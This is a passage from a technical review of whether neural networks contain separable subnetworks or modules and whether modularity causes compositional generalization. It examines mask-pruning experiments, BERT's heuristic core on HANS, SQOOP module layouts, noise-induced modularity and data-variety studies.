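The comparison between the subnetwork and the full network is unequal. Although the test sentences are new to the mask, it was trained for 300 epochs on other sentences of the same kind, while the full network had never received any. In Csordás and colleagues' SCAN experiments, by contrast, the network was trained on every kind of command and the mask on a restricted set.

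The experiment shows that the frozen weights contain a subnetwork that handles the pattern, but not that the full network uses it. The full network gave almost no correct answers on the subject pattern, so if it used the subnetwork at all, something else must have overridden the result.

A subnetwork could generalize better than the whole network if the mask removes a weight that interferes with a general rule. Suppose a general rule for attaching phrases adds 2 to the score of the correct translation. Another weight subtracts 3 when the modified noun is a subject, because modified nouns in training were always direct objects. The total is −1, and the network gives a different answer. Removing that one weight would fix the error, and the mask's training examples would only have to reveal which weight to remove. The improvement after erasing information about modified direct objects fits this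 account. An earlier study by Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller, which Kumon and Yanaka cite, also fits it. That study found that the encoder contained the linguistic information needed for such tasks but the decoder did not use it.

The search might also have built a new rule from weights the network used for other things, as masks can do in random networks. Kumon and Yanaka's masks removed so many weights that either explanation is possible. Finding the smallest number of removals that restores the correct answers would help distinguish them. If a few were enough, the network probably already had the rule.

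Kumon and Yanaka rely on Cao and colleagues for the claim that a mask learns little of the task itself. Cao and colleagues compared masks with small added networks (MLP probes) on BERT, both with its pretrained weights and with random ones:

| Task | Probe | Pretrained BERT | Random layers, pretrained word embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
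| Parts of speech | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical dependencies | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical dependencies | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |

The masks score higher than the MLPs on the trained network and, on dependencies, slightly lower on the fully random one. This makes them a better probe, but a mask with a trained output layer still scored 71.5 on parts of speech in a network with no pretraining. These masks also had one entry per neuron, whereas Kumon and Yanaka's had one per weight. A mask over single weights is far more complex by Cao and colleagues' own measure, which counts the bits needed to record a mask.

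Kumon and Yanaka report no control with random weights. Another useful control would be to train masks on a false pattern, such as one where "in the room" always describes the wrong noun. If these masks also reached 91 percent, the original result would be weak evidence of what the network had learned.

Some other results limit what the masks could have done. The same search reached only 12.4 percent on subjects in parsing, so it can't produce every behaviour the examples call for. The most convincing evidence that these networks can generalize with syntax comes from an experiment without a mask, in which the full network itself learned to apply a structure from one kind of modifier to another. The researchers added training sentences in which a relative clause modifies an indirect object, as in "gave the girl who laughed a hat". The training set still had no prepositional phrases in that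 position, but the full network's accuracy on them rose by about 40 points in both tasks. Nearly all of this gain disappeared when the researchers erased the syntax of those phrases.

### Better subnetworks in biased image classifiers

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues found much the same thing earlier in image classifiers (*Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, 2021). They trained networks on coloured digits whose colour usually matched the digit, so the networks came to rely on colour. Within such a network they found a subnetwork that relied on the digit's shape. They too trained the mask on data like the test data, where colour was no longer a reliable clue. Their practical method searches without this extra information, but it then resets the chosen weights to their starting values and retrains them. Its better results therefore show that the subnetwork's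 structure is good for learning, but not that the original network already had the ability.

The method failed in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which tested it on two-part pictures in which an easy but misleading part always agreed with the label in training. The subnetworks did no better than chance once that part stopped being informative. The paper attributes this to the network having ignored the harder part completely, which left no unbiased subnetwork to find. However, the easy part also predicted the label perfectly during the mask search, so nothing in the search favored subnetworks that used the harder part.

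De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, avoid most of these problems. They freeze the weights and train the mask only on the biased data that the network itself learned from. Their test also uses digits, with a background colour that nearly always matches the digit in training. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test pictures, using the final mask from each search:

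| Training pictures with matching colour | Full network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.9% | 95.7% |
| 99.5% | 75.1% | 91.2% |
| 99.7% | 66.1% | 88.3% |

The mask selects whole filters rather than individual weights, so it has far fewer entries. Removing filters at random, or those with the smallest weights, never raised accuracy above the full network's. This is much better evidence than Kumon and Yanaka's that the network already contained the useful parts, because it had trained on every example used in the search.

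The researchers still guided the search in two ways. They labelled each picture with its colour and gave more weight to the rare pictures in which colour and digit disagree. With ten digits and 99 percent matching colours, each of these exceptions counts as much as 891 ordinary pictures. They also added a penalty that favours removing filters that reveal the colour. When they chose the best mask on validation data, accuracy was 96.1 percent with both aids and 91.9 percent with neither. A mask can therefore improve on the full network without either aid, but most of the gain came from the aids.

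The method did not always help. On small photographs with a different visual corruption for each class, the subnetwork was more accurate than the full network (55.4 against 47.2 percent) when 95 percent of the training pictures followed the bias. At 99 percent, its average accuracy was lower than the full network's (23.1 against 26.9 percent), and results varied widely between runs. De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge that the search can succeed only if the network contains an unbiased subnetwork.

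### Subnetworks that share a core of heuristics

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked in BERT for two subnetworks that compete to determine the answer, one that generalizes and one that uses shortcuts, but did not find them. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on HANS, a set of examples designed to defeat shortcuts. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor", although both sentences use the same words.

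Their masks kept or removed whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. They avoided masking single weights because earlier work had shown that this can produce behaviour completely different from the original network's. They trained the masks to reproduce the full network's answers, not to do well on HANS. Twelve searches, each removing half of the network, found subnetworks whose accuracy on ordinary examples was within about 3 points of the full network's. But on one kind of HANS example, the subnetworks' accuracy ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 percent.

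The full network scored 33.0 percent on that kind, so a subnetwork can beat its network on a pattern even when nobody has trained the mask on that pattern. But the subnetwork that scored 50.2 percent got only 19.5 percent on sentences with subject and object swapped, where the full network got 86.7 percent. No subnetwork with more than 30 percent removed generalized as well as the full network overall. An improvement on a single pattern, such as the one Kumon and Yanaka found, may therefore come with losses on other new, untested patterns.

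Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that did not generalize at all. They were also there early in training, before BERT could handle the HANS examples. Several of them simply link words that occur in both sentences, which is the kind of shortcut that HANS is meant to expose. Bhaskar and colleagues call these heads the heuristic core. If they were rivals of a generalizing subnetwork, removing them from the full network should have improved its accuracy on HANS:

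| Heads removed from BERT | Ordinary examples | Subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the core, on average | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| One core head (layer 4, head 0) | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three core heads | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Removing three of these heads instead ruined it. BERT has to match the repeated words before it can detect that "doctor" and "president" have changed places, and other heads seem to use that match. As BERT learned to generalize, the smallest subnetwork that could match its accuracy on HANS also grew, which is consistent with BERT adding heads to the core rather than switching to a separate solution.

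Kumon and Yanaka's translation network also kept its early method while it learned to use more syntax. It is unknown whether the later method depends on the earlier one, as it does in BERT. One test would be to locate the weights behind the early method and remove them. If the two methods are separate, the remaining subnetwork should still translate many of the new sentences correctly. If the later method builds on the earlier one, the subnetwork should fail on nearly all of them.

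## Experiments that vary modularity and measure generalization

Kumon and Yanaka's subnetwork handled a missing pattern better than the whole network did, and the vision transformers that kept colour and shape more separate did better on new pairings. Neither result shows that separable parts cause better generalization, because something else, such as pretraining, could improve both separability and generalization. To test for a causal effect, an experimenter has to change how modular a network is, keep everything else the same, and measure how well the network handles new combinations.

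### A tree and a chain built from the same modules

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, came close to this design. In their task, SQOOP, a network receives a picture of five scattered letters and digits and a yes-or-no question, such as whether an A is to the left of a B. With 36 characters and 4 relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each first character has only one partner in training, so the training set covers 144 questions and the test uses the other 4,896. Every version has about a million training examples, so a shortage of pictures can't explain a failure.

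Each network has three modules, one for each word of the question. In the tree layout, the modules for the two characters process the picture separately, and the module for the relation combines their outputs. In the chain layout, the first character's module passes its output to the second character's module, which passes its output to the relation module.

The tree was almost perfect on the hardest version. The chain did barely better than guessing, even when each character had 18 partners in training. It easily learned the task when training covered every pair. Both networks have a separate module for each word, but only the tree's wiring matches the structure of the question.

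A likely reason the chain failed is that the module for B receives only the previous module's output, not the picture. In the hardest version, that previous module nearly always belongs to the same one or two characters during training, so a new question gives B's module a kind of input it never received before. Giving every module direct access to the picture helped a lot, but the network still did only about as well as general-purpose ones.

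Two of those general-purpose networks, FiLM and MAC, could learn the full task. On the hardest version, FiLM got 35 percent of the new questions wrong and MAC 14 percent. But 3 of MAC's 15 runs got only about 0.5 percent wrong, and in the successful runs one unit focused on the first character and another on the second. Networks can therefore sometimes learn to divide the task suitably without a built-in tree, though most of these didn't.

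In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) later varied the degree of modularity on three visual question answering datasets, including SQOOP. The degree of modularity had a large effect on generalization, especially at the stage that first processes the image.

### Letting the network choose its layout

Bahdanau and colleagues also let training choose between the tree and the chain. The network averaged the two layouts' answers, weighted by a probability that training could adjust. They tried two kinds of module: "Residual" modules, whose weights all depend on the word, and "Find" modules, which share most weights between words. These are the results on the hardest version:

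| Module | Initial probability of tree | Final probability of tree | Error on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

Training did not reliably find the better layout. Networks that started with a 10 percent chance of using the tree kept using the chain, and the researchers point out that even 10 percent would be a lucky start on a harder task with many possible layouts.

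The second row is odd because the network generalized well without ever converging on the tree. The network may have contained a good tree alongside a useless chain. If the tree always assigns probability 1 to the right answer, a weight of 0.56 is enough to override the chain. If the chain also assigns probability 1 to its answer but is right only half the time, the average loss should be about half of −log 0.56, or 0.29, which is close to the measured 0.27.

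In another experiment, the researchers fixed the tree layout and let each module learn which words to respond to. The error was 27 percent with one partner per character, but 9 of 10 runs were almost perfect with two partners. With one partner, the first character determines the second, so training does little to make the modules respond to different words, and networks whose modules focused on different characters tended to have lower error. With two partners, many networks generalized well even though their modules mixed the words, so slightly more varied data made it less important for the modules to divide the words cleanly.

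### Why a nearly correct division can fail

Jarvis and colleagues analysed the problem mathematically, using the navigation task from the first section. In that task, either an object's features or its unique position number is enough to work out the turns, and the network must also produce a memorised action for each object. They call the network's solution systematic if it uses only the features to work out the turns.

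Three randomly chosen objects give enough information to a module that receives only the features, unless two of the objects are opposites in every feature. The chance that no two are opposites is 6/7 × 4/6, or 57 percent. With four objects, the chance of having enough information is 91 percent.

For linear networks trained by gradient descent from small weights, Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network never learns a fully systematic solution to these tasks. A network with separate modules for the turns and the memorised actions also fails if the module for the turns still receives the position numbers. Only a network that separates both the inputs and the outputs learns a fully systematic solution.

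As a smaller example of what goes wrong, suppose a module must output an object's size, with 1 for large and −1 for small. Its inputs are the object's size, its colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and one label input per object, which is 1 for that object and 0 for all others. The module has a single layer of weights, all starting at zero, and trains on a large red object and a small red one.

Both examples push the size weight in the same direction, while only one example changes each label's weight. The size weight therefore grows twice as fast as the label weights, and training stops when the size weight reaches 2/3 and the label weights reach ±1/3. For the large red object, this gives the correct output, 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. A large blue object has a label that never occurred in training, so its output is only 2/3. If the labels have a value of 2 instead of 1, that output falls to 1/3. Without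 the labels, the size weight would be 1 and the outputs for both blue objects would be correct.

Giving the memorised actions to another module would not help here, because the labels would still reach the module that reports size. Training on more objects helps. In the three-feature version with labels of value 1, training on all eight objects raises the feature's weight to 8/9, but it never reaches 1.

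Whether this counts as a failure depends partly on how failure is defined. An output of 2/3 still has the correct sign, so a network that only had to choose between large and small would be correct. The theorem also concerns data in which unique labels compete with the features. When Jarvis and colleagues removed the labels from both inputs and outputs, an undivided network generalized from three objects to the other five.

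They also tested nonlinear networks on pictures of three handwritten digits side by side. Each network had to name each digit and give the whole number as one of 1,000 separate classes. One network used the same convolutional layers for both tasks, while another had separate layers for each task, with half as many filters. Only the network with separate layers named the digits with almost no error on test pictures.

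This result supports the idea that memorising an answer can spoil features that another task needs. The experiment did not test separate parts for separate digits, because one half of the divided network handled all three. It also did not test the strict separation of inputs that the theory requires, because both halves received the whole image.

### Modules that arise from noise

The experimenter designed the modules in these networks. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) instead encouraged ordinary networks to form their own modules. They trained fully connected networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a different function of one input. During training they added random noise to each hidden unit, with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the unit's activity.

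With α = 0, the noise was the same for every unit and the networks mixed all the inputs. With α = 1 or 2, more active units had more noise, and the networks divided into four separate pathways. To get the same effect without noise, the researchers added a penalty to the loss. For every connection, the penalty multiplies the squared weight by the sending unit's activity raised to the power α.

When α = 0, this is the usual penalty on large weights, and mixing the inputs does not increase it. Even α = 2 does not favour modules in a linear network. For example, after rescaling, the two hidden units in the sum-and-difference network from the first section have the same total squared activity as units that carry colour and shape separately, so the penalty is the same. The units must also respond nonlinearly. Activation functions that level off, such as tanh, worked less well than ones that keep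 rising.

The method needs a lot of data. To learn that an output depends on only one of D inputs, the network needs examples that are close together in all D dimensions. The researchers estimate that the number required grows roughly as D × m^D, where m is the number needed for one input. If m is 5, two inputs require about 50 examples and four require about 2,500. A network that already had the right modules could need only about m examples.

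Such modules are of limited help for generalization because they form only after the training data densely cover the possible inputs, when few new combinations are left.

Qian and colleagues did not test new combinations with the networks that had formed their own modules. They used networks with built-in modules and an ordinary weight penalty. The main task was to compute

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

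for points inside a circle of radius 1. In training, x₁ and x₂ had the same sign, and in the test they had opposite signs. Every value of each input was familiar, but not the combinations.

The modular network processed x₁ and x₂ separately before combining them. A fully connected network had the same number of units and layers but didn't separate the inputs. A third network had the same narrow connection between its early and late layers as the modular one, but mixed the inputs from the start. Because the outputs are continuous, the researchers measured squared error instead of accuracy. The modular network's error was nearly the same on familiar and new combinations, while the other two networks did much worse on the new ones. The results were the same with randomly generated wave functions.

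This is good evidence that built-in modules can improve generalization, and the third network shows that the narrow connection alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the modules matched the task exactly, because the function can be written as a calculation on x₁ plus a calculation on x₂, followed by one more step, and the modular network computes in that form. The experiment provides little evidence about modules that divide a task in the wrong place.

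Even with the right modules, two or three of every 20 runs failed on the new combinations. These networks squared each input but kept its sign, then ignored the sign of the total. In a simplified version, the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.25 and 0.25, and the output is exp(−2 × 0.5) = 0.37, which is correct. The inputs 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel, so the output is 1 instead of 0.37. The network has two separate modules and a step that combines them, and it fits all the training data, but it has learned the wrong functions. The reported averages leave out the five best and five worst runs, so they exclude these failures.

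There may be more efficient ways to discover modules. Schug et al. (2024), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, identified conditions under which networks that learn across many tasks can find modules that generalize, without training on an exponential number of combinations. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) describes a rule that aligns modules with the parts of a task before the main training begins. When the input contained several photographs, each module became sensitive to a single photograph. The study also tests a modular network with random starting weights, which is a useful control because its modules have not been aligned with the task.

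### A narrow range of depth and connectivity

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for modular structure by removing neurons and changing the number of layers. It followed up Kumar and colleagues' work on entangled networks that generate pictures. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so one network draws one picture. The main pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites.

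The procedure alternates between pruning and retraining. For each neuron in a layer, the program finds the neuron with the most similar activity across the picture. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the program removes one of the two at random, then retrains the rest. The threshold is one divided by the number of active neurons in the layer. With 20 active neurons it is 0.05, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns, so the program can remove neurons that are only slightly alike. For the skull, this procedure reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343.

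The researchers change one weight at a time, ask a vision-language model about the new picture, and score the result by the proportion of weights that pass. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three pictures, with the same number of weights left. Similarity-based pruning always scored above 0, but as low as 0.05 on the skull. The best network for the skull had 12 layers, and the visible structure disappeared with 11 or 13.

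It is unclear what the score measures. According to the main text, a weight counts as compositional if the model answers yes when asked whether the object is still recognizable. But the question in the printed prompt is whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way, so a yes would mean the opposite. On either reading, the score measures the effect of changing one weight, not whether the network has separable subroutines.

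Do and colleagues also offer a theory of why the range is narrow. For a task with P parts and a network with W neurons in each of L layers, they derive this upper bound on the share of good solutions that are compositional:

W! / [(W − P)! × W^(P(L−1))]

The bound falls sharply with each extra layer. With three or more layers it also falls as networks become wider, but with two layers it rises towards 1, so it gives no reason to expect fewer compositional solutions in wide two-layer networks. For three parts, the best size is six neurons in each of two layers, where the formula gives 120/216, or 0.56. The paper's table gives 0.0026 for the same case, apparently because it uses L instead of L − 1 in the exponent. Neither upper bound supports the paper's argument that nearly every good solution at the best size must be compositional, which would require a share close to 1.

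The experiment tested the theory by training small networks to add striped patterns together. Compositional solutions were most common at the predicted width, but across a range of about two to four layers, which is broader than the result for the skull.

None of this tests generalization to new combinations. The networks trained on all eight combinations of the three stripe patterns. Leaving out two or three would have shown whether the networks with the clearest structure also handle unseen combinations. In the main experiments, the researchers trained each network on only one picture. When they trained one network on all three, they found no compositional structure. They encouraged structure through pruning and then searched for the depth where it was clearest. Retraining, network size and the choice of optimizer also affected the result.

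### When modules bring little or no gain

Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, separated the effect of modules from the effect of better data. They used gSCAN, a version of SCAN in which commands guide an agent around a grid. Their modular network had separate parts for perception, planning a route, interacting with objects, and changing the manner of movement, as in "while spinning". They also created training data with 150 extra adverbs. The table gives the percentage of commands that each network carried out exactly:

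| Test | Ordinary network | Modules only | Extra adverbs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cautiously", after five examples | 1.1 | 11.4 | 76.3 | 80.0 |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 19.0 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 76.8 |
| Yellow squares | 30.1 | 59.7 | 22.9 | 59.7 |
| New direction | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Modules and extra adverbs each did little on their own for "pull while spinning", but together they raised accuracy to 77 percent. With modules only, the results varied so much between runs (±32 points) that the small gain may be chance. For "cautiously", nearly all the improvement came from the data, and adding just one very similar adverb produced almost the whole gain. Ruis and Lake suggest that the models may generalize by finding the nearest familiar case.

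The researchers also trained each module separately on correct intermediate answers, such as the location of the target, whereas the ordinary network had only the final actions. That extra information could explain the modular network's higher score on yellow squares. A network trained on the same intermediate answers but with shared layers would be a fairer comparison. On the same test, an earlier transformer by Qiu and colleagues scored 99.9 percent without these four modules.

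*Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) describes two earlier studies of disentangled representations, in which each internal number stands for one property such as colour. In the image-generating networks they studied, disentanglement had no correlation with compositional generalization, or even a negative one. These studies measured the network's internal code, not separate subnetworks, so they don't contradict the tree result. But they show that separating the properties isn't enough if later layers can't use them in new combinations.

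### Generalization from more varied data

Standard networks can also generalize without built-in modules. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that larger networks and more data were enough, provided the training examples sufficiently covered the range of tasks. This counts against the view that designers have to supply modules. It doesn't show that the larger networks lack modules, since training may have produced separable parts that nobody looked for.

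The variety of training data seems to matter more for generalization than the amount. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of training images separately from the variety of concepts and combinations in them. Increasing the variety improved generalization, but adding images alone did not. As variety increased, the networks' internal representations also became more orderly, with each combination represented roughly as the sum of its properties.

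More varied data could therefore improve both internal structure and generalization, so a correlation between the two would not show that one causes the other. Bahdanau and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their networks generalized much more easily when each character had two partners instead of one.

The choice of test combinations can also make a network look more compositional than it is. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained to give an answer directly scored 70 to 100 percent on some sets of new combinations and almost zero on others, even when each combination had only two steps. The high scores occurred when the new combinations were equivalent to ones in training. For example, "reverse, then do nothing" is the same function as "do nothing, then reverse", so a network that has learned the first can get the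 second right without combining separate parts. A modular network and an ordinary one might both do well on such a test.

An experimenter could use the noise penalty to test more directly whether modularity improves generalization. They could train identical networks with and without the penalty on the same incomplete set of combinations, then use ablation to check which networks had formed separable parts. If the penalty improved performance on the missing combinations only when it also produced separable parts, that would be good evidence that modularity was responsible. The evidence would be stronger still if a penalty of the same strength that did not produce modules gave no improvement.
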